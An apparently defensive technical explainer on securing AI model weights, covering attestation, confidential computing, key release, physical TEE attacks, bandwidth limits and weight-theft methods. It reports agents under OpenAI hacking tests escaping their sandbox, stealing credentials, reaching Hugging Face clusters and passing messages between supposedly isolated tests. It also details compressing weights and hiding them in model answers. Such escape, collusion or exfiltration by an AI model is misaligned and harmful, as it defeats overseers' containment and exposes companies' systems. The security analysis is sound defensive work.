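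Kernel modules are code, often drivers, that a running kernel can load. On a training node, an unknown module may well be harmless. Google Cloud describes difficulties with Secure Boot on GPU machines that need modules from outside the official Linux distribution, so a likely cause is a driver update that nobody added to the reference list. An unknown module is more serious in a weight enclave that follows the draft SL5 standard. Thiergart and colleagues allow only tested and signed software there, and the NIST control they build on can extend this rule to individual drivers. If the company enforces the rule at that level, an unknown module in the log means that someone has bypassed it.

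The computing time lost to a false alarm depends on how the job uses its nodes. In many large training runs, all the nodes exchange results at every step, so losing one stops the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that a job runs on 1,000 nodes with eight accelerators each, saves a checkpoint every hour and takes 20 minutes to restart. An interruption at a random moment wastes an average of 30 minutes of work plus the restart, or about 6,700 accelerator-hours in total. Replacing the node just after a checkpoint wastes only the restart time, about 2,700 accelerator-hours, so there is good reason to wait for a checkpoint when the only problem is old firmware.

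Even rare errors disrupt a job when checks are frequent. If each node reports every ten minutes, the verifier handles 144,000 reports a day. With one false failure per 100,000 reports, the job would stop 1.4 times a day and lose about 5% of its time. Retrying removes nearly all of these failures if they are random, such as those caused by a dropped network packet, but it doesn't help when the reference values are wrong, because the node will fail again. Since Google traced most of its failures to software updates, a company should avoid changing the nodes' software during a run where it can, and try each new version on a few spare machines first.

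A company is under the most pressure to fail open when reports are missing. A single node that stops reporting could be broken or compromised, and the company can replace it in either case. Birkholz and colleagues describe a stricter safeguard for machines that malware prevents from restarting. A timer in protected hardware forces a restart unless it keeps receiving fresh attestation results.

If all 1,000 nodes stop responding at once, the verifier has probably failed, and letting every credential expire would end the job. The company can run a second verifier to make this less likely. It can also let two authorised people extend the credentials of nodes that passed their last check, for an hour at most. An attacker might disable the verifier to get this extension, so the extended credentials should allow a node only to continue its current job and save new checkpoints. Any request to read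 other weights should wait until the verifier is working again.

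## Releasing weights only to attested hardware

A node that has passed attestation still holds the weights in ordinary memory, where an attacker who later gains administrator rights can read them. Confidential computing addresses this by processing the weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor-protected area whose memory the host's operating system and administrator cannot read.

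*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), sets out a design for running models inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware keeps every other program, including the kernel, out of the TEE's memory and disables debugging tools that could read or alter the program inside. It can also sign a report identifying that program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two common forms of TEE, protect a whole virtual machine.

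Homomorphic encryption would in principle let a server compute on weights without decrypting them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for models of this size. The server therefore has to decrypt the weights somewhere, and the design is meant to make that possible only inside the TEE.

### How the key reaches the hardware

Call the weights *W*. The company encrypts them with a data key *D*, then encrypts *D* with a second key *K*. Writing E(*k*, *x*) for *x* encrypted with key *k*, it stores

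E(*D*, *W*) and E(*K*, *D*)

in ordinary cloud storage and keeps *K* in a separate key service. With two keys, the service only has to process a data key of perhaps 32 bytes, rather than a 140-gigabyte model. A server then obtains the weights as follows.

1. The host starts a TEE on its CPU, loads the inference program into it and copies in both encrypted items.
2. The program creates a temporary key pair inside the TEE. Call the public half *P*.
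3. The CPU signs a report containing *P* and a measurement of the program. The accelerator signs a report on its own state.
4. The program sends both reports and E(*K*, *D*) to the key service through an encrypted connection.
5. The key service checks the signatures and compares the measurements with its approved list. If they match, it recovers *D* and returns E(*P*, *D*).
6. The program uses its private key to recover *D*, then uses *D* to decrypt the weights.
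7. The program encrypts the weights again for the journey to the accelerator, which decrypts them in its own protected memory.

The host relays every message but never has *D* in readable form. It cannot replace *P* with a public key of its own, because the CPU's signature covers *P*.

Step 7 requires an accelerator that supports confidential computing, as NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre models do. A company can attach an older accelerator to the CPU's TEE instead, but the weights then travel between the two chips unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight". They also describe a stricter arrangement in which the accelerator obtains *D* directly, so the CPU handles only encrypted weights and needs no TEE.

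### Who has to be trusted

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides responsibility for such a system among several parties, so that none needs access to everything. The table combines this division with the risks that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe.

| Step | Who must be trusted | For what | If the trust is misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the weights | Model owner | Leaving no readable copy elsewhere | A thief takes the unencrypted copy |
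| Building the program for the TEE | Model owner and software supplier | Code that does not leak, and accurate measurements | The approved program itself gives away the weights |
| Running the host | Platform operator | Keeping the service available | The service stops, but the weights stay encrypted |
| Attesting the CPU and accelerator | Chip makers | Sound isolation and secret signing keys | A false machine can pass as a genuine one |
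| Releasing the key | Whoever runs the key service | Correct measurements and rules | An attacker can have *D* released to a program of their own |

The design requires the least trust in the platform operator. An attacker who takes over the host can turn it off, but should not be able to read the weights.

Much of the trust moves to the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it:

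- The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient. But an attacker who takes over the company's administrator account there can edit the release rules, grant themselves access and decrypt the weights.
- A key service on the company's own machine is out of reach of that account. The company then has to build it securely, protect its connection to the servers and get the checking of attestation reports right, which is difficult.
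- A key service inside the TEE means that the key never leaves protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively demanding this option. It is awkward to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage and would have to stay running to remember the key.

Anyone who can edit the release rules can in practice read the weights, and their permission lasts until someone removes it. The company should therefore list these people in its access inventory and require two of them to approve each change to the rules. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

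The program inside the TEE also needs protection, since a compromised build system could add code that leaks the weights. One defence is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces the same program. The model owner and the cloud provider can each build it and compare the results, so an attacker would have to corrupt both build systems in the same way to go undetected.

### Inference and training

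This design suits inference well because the weights do not change and a server may go weeks without reloading them. The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers only inference and leaves out the connections between accelerators that share a model.

Protecting a training run is harder because the accelerators exchange results at every step, often between servers, and all of those connections need encryption. The job also writes checkpoints throughout the run, and the TEE has to encrypt each one before it reaches storage. The key service has to give the key to any approved node that later resumes the job.

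Researchers also want to examine and modify the weights during development. If they do this on an ordinary server, an attacker can bypass the TEE by stealing the readable copy there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the company either harden its training servers and destroy the readable weights once it has an encrypted version, or train the model inside TEEs. Destroying the readable weights works only if the company finds every checkpoint and backup. Training inside TEEs avoids that search, but *AI Security Priorities* notes that current work on confidential computing for AI deals mainly with inference.

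### Measured overheads

The most detailed recent measurements are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). They ran each workload with confidential computing on and off, using one server with an Intel CPU and eight NVIDIA Blackwell B200 accelerators. The table shows the slowdown as lost output for inference and extra time per step for training. A token is a word or part of a word.

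| Workload | Parameters | Accelerators | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, standard software (Qwen3) | 8 billion | 1 | 34–39% |
| Inference, modified software (Qwen2.5) | 72 billion | 1 | Median 1.2%, worst case 6.5% |
| Inference, 2,048-token answers (MiniMax-M2.7) | 229 billion | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same | 229 billion | 8 | About 3% |
| Inference, 256-token answers (MiniMax-M2.7) | 229 billion | 8 | About 14% |
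| Training, 16-bit numbers | 41 billion | 8 | 13% |
| Training, 8-bit numbers | 41 billion | 8 | 24% |
| Training, mixture-of-experts model | About 43 billion | 8 | 11% |

Software caused most of the 34–39% loss. Normally the server copies each finished token back to the CPU while the accelerator starts on the next one. In confidential mode the accelerator had to wait for each copy to finish, until Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a worker thread that runs alongside the rest of the program. The serving programs they tested did not yet include this change by default, so a company that only switches on confidential mode may see the full 34–39% loss.

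Each command from the CPU to the accelerator also takes longer, because the two chips encrypt it. The extra time is roughly

number of commands per step × 12 microseconds

For about 185 commands, this gives 2.2 milliseconds, close to the 2.28 milliseconds measured on a 9-billion-parameter model. Software can bundle a step's commands into one, which reduced the slowdown in a synthetic test from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

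Encrypting traffic between accelerators reduced the bandwidth between them by 10% to 18%, a slowdown that software cannot remove. This traffic takes up little of the time a model spends generating long answers, but much more of the time spent on training. Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire overhead in training to this encryption.

Saving checkpoints should add little to that. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers between CPU and accelerator at 3.5 gigabytes per second in confidential mode and 51.6 without it, although another of their tests reached about 10 in confidential mode. At 3.5 gigabytes per second, a 140-gigabyte checkpoint takes 40 seconds to transfer, compared with about three without confidential mode. Saving one every hour takes about 1% of a job's time, or less if several accelerators each save a part.

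The training figures may not hold for a large run, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. Confidential mode blocks that traffic's usual direct route from the network card to the accelerator's memory and sends the data through the CPU. A run on thousands of accelerators could therefore lose more than 13% of its performance. Asad and Grunseid also did not test whether the protection withstands an attack. Both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if customers find the performance loss acceptable.

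*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) summarises two studies of Hopper, NVIDIA's previous generation, that also found overhead from moving data. Zhu and colleagues identified transfers between CPU and accelerator as an important source of overhead, and Martinez Ibarra and colleagues found that replacing one model with another took longer in confidential mode. Servers that often switch models will therefore lose more performance than those that keep one loaded.

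Confidential mode also disables precise timers and detailed profiling on the accelerator, because these could leak protected data. Engineers trying to diagnose a slow job may be tempted to restart the TEE in debug mode, but that mode also lets an attacker on the host observe the TEE. The key service should refuse to release a key to any TEE in debug mode.

### Flawed programs and stolen ciphertext

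An approved program can still have a bug that lets an attacker on the host run code inside the TEE and read the weights. The attacker can exploit such a bug by sending the program malformed data or impersonating a server it contacts. NVIDIA says its design does not protect against vulnerable inference code.

Such bugs are likely in a large program. An inference program may include the Linux kernel, PyTorch (a common machine-learning library) and many smaller components. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty system image and adding only what the program needs.

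The company also has to remove flawed versions from the key service's approved list, as it does with outdated reference values. Otherwise an attacker who controls a host can start an old version and exploit its known flaw once that version has the key.

Encrypted weights also need protection from theft, because an attacker can copy them now and wait for a mistake at the key service or an advance in code-breaking. Changing *K* later protects only copies encrypted afterwards, so the company must destroy the old key or keep it secret for as long as the model matters.

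### Side channels

A side channel reveals secret data through an indirect effect, such as how long a calculation takes. TEEs that encrypt memory can have a side channel because the encryption is often deterministic, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. Someone who watches the encrypted memory can tell when a value repeats, and may be able to work out the value.

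Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through a side channel of this kind. Other attacks on TEEs exploit ordinary flaws. CacheWarp, published in 2023, was the first software-based attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. In February 2025, Google disclosed a weakness in how AMD processors checked updates to their internal code that let malicious updates load. A company therefore has to install the chip makers' fixes promptly and have its key service reject machines without them.

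### Physical attacks on memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a device placed between a server's memory and the rest of the machine, to capture data moving to or from memory. According to SecurityWeek, Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which Intel's and AMD's latest TEEs use, and its interposer costs less than $1,000 to build.

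According to Briefly's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, which quotes an Ars Technica article, a TEE.fail attacker needs both the device and control of the server's kernel, and the attack takes about three minutes. The equipment fits even the smallest budget on RAND's scale, so the main obstacle is physical access to the machine. A technician at a data centre, a supplier who handles servers before delivery or a customer with a model on its own premises might have that access.

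The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines with trusted status. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report about a machine's software. Because NVIDIA's accelerator attestation relies on the CPU's TEE, the researchers also used extracted keys to compromise it, which would let an attacker run AI workloads without any TEE protection.

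If the key service accepts any genuine Intel machine with the right program measurement, an attacker does not need to compromise one of the AI company's servers. They could buy a server, extract its attestation key at leisure and use the key to sign a report for a host that has no TEE. The key service would then release *D*. To prevent this, the service should also check that the attestation key belongs to a machine in the company's inventory, as it would at enrolment. The attacker would then have to get physical access to one of the listed machines.

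Intel and AMD both published advisories about TEE.fail, but SC Media reported that neither intended to issue mitigations. NVIDIA also does not claim that its design stops physical attacks. The chip makers can reasonably say that they never promised this protection, but the lack of it is a serious gap for customers because TEEs are meant to reduce the trust that people must place in remote servers they do not control, according to Georgia Tech's page on *TEE.fail*. The operator of such a server has physical access to it.

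RAND's standard for SL4 and SL5 calls for TEEs with protection against physical attacks, so current commercial TEEs do not meet it on their own. Until they do, a company has to rely on locked racks, supervised maintenance and inspection of new hardware. The company has much less control over these measures on a customer's premises than in its own data centre.

### The draft SL5 standard on current accelerators

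Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to protect weights even when the host is compromised or an attacker has physical access to the hardware. Data would arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator would decrypt it. They find that current products fall short in several ways.

The draft calls for the accelerator to control memory isolation and code checking, but on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators both depend on a TEE in the CPU. An attacker who breaks the CPU's TEE can therefore also undermine the accelerator's protection, as the TEE.fail researchers did with attestation. The draft also notes that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

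Current products also lack a defence against what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks, in which someone combines individually permitted operations to extract data. For example, a layer of a model multiplies an input *x* by a matrix of weights *M*:

*y* = *Mx*

Suppose an accelerator lets the host choose *x* and read *y*, both ordinary steps in running or testing a model. If *x* has a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere, *y* is column *i* of the matrix. After one request per column, the host has all of the layer's weights, even though every operation was on the approved list.

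The draft proposes two possible solutions. With Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the company doesn't have to trust the CPU. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware attests the whole sequence of tasks. Checking that sequence could catch the matrix example, because the host would have to add steps that aren't in the approved sequence. However, a company can't add these features to accelerators it already owns. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop, so companies have to influence chip makers while a new product is still being designed.

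The other solution doesn't need the chip maker's help. Programs that run on an accelerator are also called kernels, but they are unrelated to an operating system's kernel. A fused kernel combines several operations so that the host never gets access to the intermediate results. The company would permit only fused kernels that it has verified cannot leak data, either alone or in combination. This would complicate the company's engineering, and researchers who constantly try new operations would probably find it a serious restriction. Even with verified kernels, Blackwell would still depend on the CPU's TEE.

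Neither approach protects against an attacker who opens the machine. The draft requires tamper protection for the accelerator's computing cores and memory as well.

### A secure weight module

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a more radical solution, a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all the computing on them. It resembles a hardware security module, which many companies use to store cryptographic keys and sign data without revealing the keys. The proposed secure weight module would accept a question and return an answer, and would have no command for reading the weights.

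The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, so it would have far fewer places for a bug than a server with a TEE. In one proposed design, the chip keeps the weights in memory that can be written only once, and inputs and outputs in a separate area. Fixed pathways between the two would prevent weights from reaching the output area. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected. It might be possible to prove mathematically that a device this simple cannot leak the weights. Such a proof is probably impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

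Nobody has built a weight module, which would need the power of a full accelerator inside a sealed case. Existing hardware security modules do only fairly simple calculations. The report suggests aiming for a performance loss of less than 10%. It cites estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against state attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it expects the complete module to take several years.

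A finished module would still leave gaps. A store that accepts weights only once suits inference but not training, which changes the weights at every step. An attacker could also train a copycat model on the module's answers, so the company would have to limit those answers. And someone has to make the module, load the weights and manage its keys, so the company must still trust its supply chain and a few of its own staff.

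### How experts ranked the two ideas

At a workshop for *AI Security Priorities*, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated possible security projects. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, better sharing of threat information and rules for what AI agents may do. The secure weight module ranked eighth.

The gap between confidential computing, which averaged 42.7 points, and the secure weight module, which averaged 35.5, is less meaningful than it looks. The researchers converted the experts' 1-to-5 scores to points, with a 5 worth 100 and a 4 worth only 10. With 14 raters, one expert changing a 4 to a 5 would raise a project's average by more than six points, nearly the whole gap. The module also ranked ninth until the researchers merged two related projects above it. But the experts agreed unusually closely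 about confidential computing, which makes its high rating more credible.

The researchers declared conflicts of interest. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and two of them founded it and own shares. Irregular's staff also helped design the ranking method. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The disclosure links these businesses mainly to the recommendations on testing, auditing, standards and agents, and does not mention confidential computing or the weight module. However, Irregular co-wrote the 2025 design for confidential inference under its former name. RAND's independent reviewers had the disclosure when they checked the report.

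Both ideas did poorly on cost-effectiveness, which the researchers calculated as

importance ÷ (effort × (existing projects + 1))

Confidential computing scored 0.02 and the weight module 0.03, compared with 2.29 for the highest-ranked project, a public collection of security guidance. The formula estimates what one more project would add, so the work that cloud providers and chip makers have already done lowers confidential computing's score. That work is an advantage for a company deciding whether to switch on a feature its accelerators already have.

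## Limiting what a compromised but authorised machine can do

Even a company that uses confidential computing has to plan for a training node that passes every check while an attacker controls it, perhaps through an undiscovered flaw in approved software. The node's certificate is valid and its attestation reports are clean, so other systems keep trusting it. The damage depends on what the node's ordinary permissions allow it to read, change and send out.

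### Movement inside a training cluster

Nodes in a training cluster constantly exchange data and tasks, and an attacker on one node can use those exchanges to reach the others.

Shared storage is the simplest route from a compromised node to other users' files. Nodes often share one file system so that any of them can load any dataset or resume from any checkpoint. Some network file systems accept whatever user ID a node reports, so an attacker with administrator rights on one node can report a researcher's ID and open her files.

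An attacker who controls one node can also reach others through the scheduler, which assigns jobs to nodes. If the attacker finds a researcher's token on the node, they can submit a job in her name, and the scheduler will run their code on other machines. On some clusters, every node also stores the same secret key for signing messages to the scheduler, so an attacker who controls one node can submit jobs as any user.

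Rented machines add a third kind of access, because a program running on one can usually request temporary cloud credentials from a local network address without a password. These credentials carry the permissions of the machine's assigned role. Because many different jobs run on the same node over time, administrators tend to give the role every permission that any of those jobs might need.

Many companies also use Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster in packages called containers. By default, it gives each container a service account token that lets the program call the cluster's control interface, though most programs never need to. If the account is allowed to read the cluster's stored secrets or start new containers, anyone who copies the token can do the same.

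### An identity for each job

A company can limit all of these routes by giving permissions to jobs instead of machines. Suppose job 4812 trains a model on three datasets.

1. The scheduler starts the job on 16 nodes, and each node obtains an identity for job 4812 from a system such as SPIRE.
2. A node asks for data. A storage gateway, running on separate machines, checks the identity and looks up what the job may do. It may read the three named datasets and its own latest checkpoint, and it may add new checkpoints. It may not list other folders, or overwrite or delete anything.
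3. The gateway grants access for an hour and ties it to a key on that node.
4. When the job ends, the scheduler cancels the identity.

The nodes then need no stored passwords, API keys or SSH keys. Network rules can stop containers from reaching the address that issues cloud credentials, and administrators can switch off the Kubernetes token for programs that don't use it.

On a cluster with 400 datasets, an attacker on one of these nodes could read only the three that the current job uses. But an attacker who stays on the node also gains the access of each later job. At two jobs a day, each using three different datasets, the attacker could read up to 180 datasets in 30 days. Starting every job from a clean disk image makes it harder for an attacker to stay on the node.

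Separating read and write permissions limits sabotage as well as theft. A job that cleans training data has to read the raw files and write new ones. If it is also allowed to overwrite the raw files, it could destroy the originals that someone would need to repeat the cleaning and check the result.

None of these measures protects the weights that the job itself uses. Dividing a large model among nodes may help a little. In one common training method, however, each node stores only a fraction of the weights but collects the rest, layer by layer, at every step, so a single compromised node receives the whole model.

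### What credentials on nodes opened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and ran code on machines that process datasets for Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they collected cloud and cluster credentials at node level and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI published a longer technical report in August, based on its own investigation. The credentials led to much more than the data-processing machines:

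- A fixed password in one machine's settings opened an internal database. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* relates that Hugging Face checked the database's audit log and found no changes made from the affected nodes.
- A service-account token could read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. With that secret, an agent listed about 54 Kubernetes destinations and viewed the contents of a cluster with an administrator's rights.
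- Credentials for the company's VPN allowed the agents to enrol an outside machine in it, which got them past network restrictions on the code repositories. They downloaded four private repositories.
- Hugging Face's own signing material allowed an agent to forge a token and download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account.

The agents went from one machine to administrator-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours. Dividing the systems into clusters did little to slow them, because a data-processing machine could read a secret that connected the clusters.

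Tighter permissions limited what an agent could do with credentials from another machine in the same group. That node's temporary credentials were just as easy to steal, but they let the agent do little more than look up the node and the container on it. The cluster denied the agent's attempts to list anything else or read stored secrets.

Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. The company rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced credentials and tightened its admission controls, the rules that determine whether a cluster starts a new container. Such rules can block containers that request access to their host's files. The agents used that kind of access to take over a host in one of the clusters. The disclosure gives no details of the new rules.

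OpenAI's research systems had a similar weakness. Many jobs shared one credential for Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to jobs without internet access. Agents used the shared credential to leave messages for one another there, which let agents cooperate across tests that OpenAI meant to run separately. They also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to obtain administrator credentials. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs on 5 and 6 July, but within days agents found another flaw in Artifactory and reached the internet through it. Blocking the jobs' direct internet access had not isolated them, because they could still reach Artifactory, which had internet access.

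A network restriction offers little protection if the restricted machine can remove it. On 19 July, agents gained administrator rights on one of OpenAI's clusters, then created public connection points that may have exposed some internal systems.

OpenAI has since cut these jobs off from Artifactory and begun limiting outgoing connections to approved destinations. High-risk code must run in virtual machines, with separate network limits around each virtual machine and around the cluster. Further controls should stop a job or a compromised service from changing its own limits. Some of this work was still under way when OpenAI described it.

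### Altered data, code and checkpoints

An attacker can also use a trusted node to damage a model without copying it. They might add examples to the training data, change a line of code or edit a checkpoint that the next job will load.

The agents at OpenAI came close to altering code in this way. They made Artifactory store a container image, the packaged software a cluster uses to start a container, under a trusted image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran the substitute. A node that requests an image by its digest instead of its name would reject a substitute, if the digest comes from a source the attacker cannot edit.

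#### Signed checkpoints

A company can protect checkpoints in storage by signing them. Let *Wᵢ* be the weights in checkpoint *i* and H a hash function. When a node saves *Wᵢ*, the storage gateway creates a record

*Rᵢ* = (*i*, H(*Wᵢ*), H(data), H(code), H(*Rᵢ₋₁*))

and a separate service signs it. A node that resumes the job checks the signature and computes the digest of the file it has loaded. If anyone has edited the file since the gateway received it, the digests differ. Because each record contains a digest of the previous one, an attacker cannot rewrite an old record without breaking the chain.

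An attacker could still offer the node an old checkpoint with a genuine signature. Loading it would discard weeks of training or restore a version without later safety training, so the node must get the number of the latest checkpoint from the signing service. More seriously, a hostile node can corrupt the weights before saving them, and the gateway will then accurately record the corrupted weights.

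#### Recorded lineage

The chain of records also documents a model's lineage, meaning the data, code and earlier checkpoints it came from. If the records include the nodes that took part, the company can list every model a hostile node affected and find the last checkpoint from before the intrusion.

Lineage is useful for outside data too. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to hold such data in a separate staging area until it passes screening for malicious content. They also want companies to record which version of the detector screened each item, so they can rescan it when detection improves.

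A lineage record identifies the inputs but does not show that they were harmless. It can also be false if the node itself reports which data it used, because an attacker can make the node report the approved dataset while training on another. The gateway should therefore record which files it delivered, although a compromised node may still not use them.

#### Recomputing samples

To find a node that calculates false results, the company can repeat part of the work on other machines. A machine outside the job loads a checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next one and compares the results. If it repeats each such segment with probability *f*, and the attacker has corrupted *k* segments, the chance of missing all of them is

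(1 − *f*)^*k*

Repeating 5% of the work would miss an attack on a single segment 95% of the time, but would miss an attack on 60 segments only about 5% of the time. Sampling therefore works better against long campaigns than against one well-placed change. The company should pick which segments to repeat after the job has saved its results, because an attacker who knew the choice in advance could behave correctly on those segments.

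Two uncompromised machines may get different results from the same computation, because accelerators add up long lists of rounded numbers and the total depends slightly on the order. A check that repeats the work on a second machine and compares the results therefore has to allow for small differences, and an attacker can make small changes within that allowance. Recomputation also misses poisoned data, because the second machine trains on the same data and produces the same damaged model.

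### Weight enclaves and approved code

Even if each job has its own identity, an attacker who compromises a machine can still reach the weights its current job uses, so the company also has to make those weights hard to steal. In the draft SL5 standard, a weight enclave holds the systems for training, answering questions, fine-tuning and interpretability research, which examines how a model works internally.

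The enclave is a separate part of a larger research network that itself has no connection to the internet. Each enclave must fit in one building, and no network may directly link two enclaves. Code can enter and answers can leave through controlled connections.

Control CM-7(5) in NIST's catalogue lets a computer run only programs on an approved list, whereas ordinary computers run any program that hasn't been blocked. For weight enclaves, Thiergart and colleagues also require every program to be tested and cryptographically signed, and they ban interactive coding, in which a researcher types commands and runs them immediately. An intruder who reaches an enclave therefore cannot simply upload and run a tool to copy the weights.

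The ban does not apply to the rest of the research network, where AI models can write and run experiments that nobody has fully reviewed. These experiments run in confined environments with few privileges and no direct access to the protected weights.

A list of approved programs may not stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in one of them or controls the operating system. The enclave therefore also needs a barrier that does not depend on software running on the node.

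### A hardware limit on outgoing data

NIST control SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent data theft and to test regularly whether data can get out. Thiergart and colleagues add a physical limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave. This works because weights are usually far larger than the answers people need from the model. An attacker who controls every computer in the enclave still cannot send data out faster than the hardware allows.

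One terabyte of weights, enough for 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, is 8 trillion bits. The time needed to send it is the number of bits divided by the limit:

- at 1 gigabit per second, 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours;
- at 10 megabits per second, 9.3 days;
- at 1 megabit per second, 93 days.

These times assume that the attacker can use the connection's full bandwidth. Legitimate traffic would slow the theft, but holding the same model in several enclaves would speed it up, since an attacker inside three of them could take a third of the weights from each.

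The limit has to cover every route out of the enclave, including the connections for monitoring and maintenance. Thiergart and colleagues also require shielded racks, partly because an advanced model might be able to send signals through its hardware's electromagnetic emissions. Exports on storage media bypass the limit, so they need approval from two people.

A limit of 1 megabit per second still lets 10.8 gigabytes leave in a day, enough for a great deal of source code or a very large number of encryption keys. Monitoring has to catch the theft of these smaller secrets.

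### Compressing stolen weights

A thief can compress the weights before sending them. Companies already compress models by a factor of up to four to run them more cheaply, but those compressed models must be ready for immediate use. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) dropped this requirement in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, since a thief can spend time repairing the model afterwards.

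The method divides each layer's weights into small groups and finds a limited set of typical groups, called a codebook. It replaces each group with the number of the closest codebook entry, then repeats the process up to four times on the errors that remain. To restore the model, the thief uses the codebook entries to rebuild approximate weights, then trains the model further.

Brown and colleagues tested the method on two small open-weight models from the Qwen2 family, whose weights normally use 16 bits each. They measured quality with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

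| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 7.9 times | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 13.9 times | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 27.6 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5.3 times | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7.1 times | 61.2 |
| | 1.52 | 10.5 times | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits. Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is 13.9. The larger model lost 22 points, although it was compressed less. During restoration, they trained it on only 50 million tokens, compared with a billion for the smaller model, so more training might have recovered some of the loss.

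They also suggest that Llama-3-70B, a larger model from Meta, may be compressible by 160 times. They based this figure on how closely the restored weights matched the originals. They did not fully test how well the restored model answered questions, so this ratio might be possible but has not been demonstrated.

The table below applies these ratios to one terabyte of 16-bit weights. If the company stores its weights at 8 bits each, a thief who compresses them to a given number of bits would get only half the compression ratio.

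| Outgoing limit | No compression | 4 times | 13.9 times | 160 times (unproven) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 10 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 16 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days | 6.7 days | 14 hours |

If an intruder compressed the weights 13.9 times, stealing them through a limit of 1 megabit per second would take under a week. Without compression, that limit would look safe to a company that expects to notice an intruder within a month. To make stealing the compressed weights take a year, the company would need a limit of about 18 kilobits per second, slower than a telephone modem of the mid-1990s. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet chosen thresholds, and they should allow for compression when they do.

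Brown and colleagues also tried changing the weights to make theft harder or easier to trace. Training a model to resist compression raised the cost of compressing it by only 3–10%. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, was also weak because a standard matrix calculation undid much of the rearrangement. A hidden watermark that recorded where and when a copy was made worked better. The researchers could still read it after further training, but they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. A watermark can help a company trace a leak only after the stolen copy is found.

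### Checking the answers that leave

On a server that answers questions, an attacker may not need a separate connection at all. Brown and colleagues studied a thief who controls the server, opens many customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers to them. The theft then takes this many days:

*T* = *M* ÷ (*r* × *E* × *N* × *s*)

Here *M* is the model's size in bits, *r* the compression ratio, *E* the number of bits sent to each user per day, *N* the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* the share of each answer that can carry hidden data.

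For a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, they assumed 200,000 accounts, ten pages of text per account per day and a hidden share of one tenth. Without compression, the theft would take 6,000 days. Compression of 32 times, slightly beyond the strongest in their Qwen2 tests, would cut this to 188 days. If each account also received one image a day, the theft would take 118 days without compression and under four days with it.

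If the chance of detection were 0.1% each day, the thief in the text-only case would finish undetected about 0.2% of the time without compression and 83% of the time with it. The researchers acknowledge that this fixed chance is a simplification, since a thief who does more is probably easier to notice.

Inspecting the format of outgoing traffic would not reveal this theft, because every message looks like a normal answer. Brown and colleagues cite work by Rinberg and colleagues on inference verification, which makes it harder to hide data in answers. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server uses a random number to choose one. An attacker can instead choose plausible tokens that encode hidden data. If the random numbers come from a secret seed, a separate machine that also knows the seed can check for this by rerunning the question and determining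 which tokens the server should have chosen.

Checking a small sample of a model's answers may be enough to catch a large theft. Brown and colleagues cite a method that hides about five bits of data in each word, so a 500-word answer can carry 2,500 bits. One terabyte of weights, compressed by a factor of 13.9, would need about 230 million such answers. If the company checks one answer in 10,000, it will on average check its first altered answer after about 3 megabytes have left.

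In practice, small numerical differences between accelerators can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely, so the checker has to tolerate some mismatches. A patient attacker could hide data by altering only those choices, though each answer would carry less of it. Data hidden in the timing of answers would also escape the check. And the checking machine needs its own copy of the weights, so the company has another host to protect.

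### The cost to research

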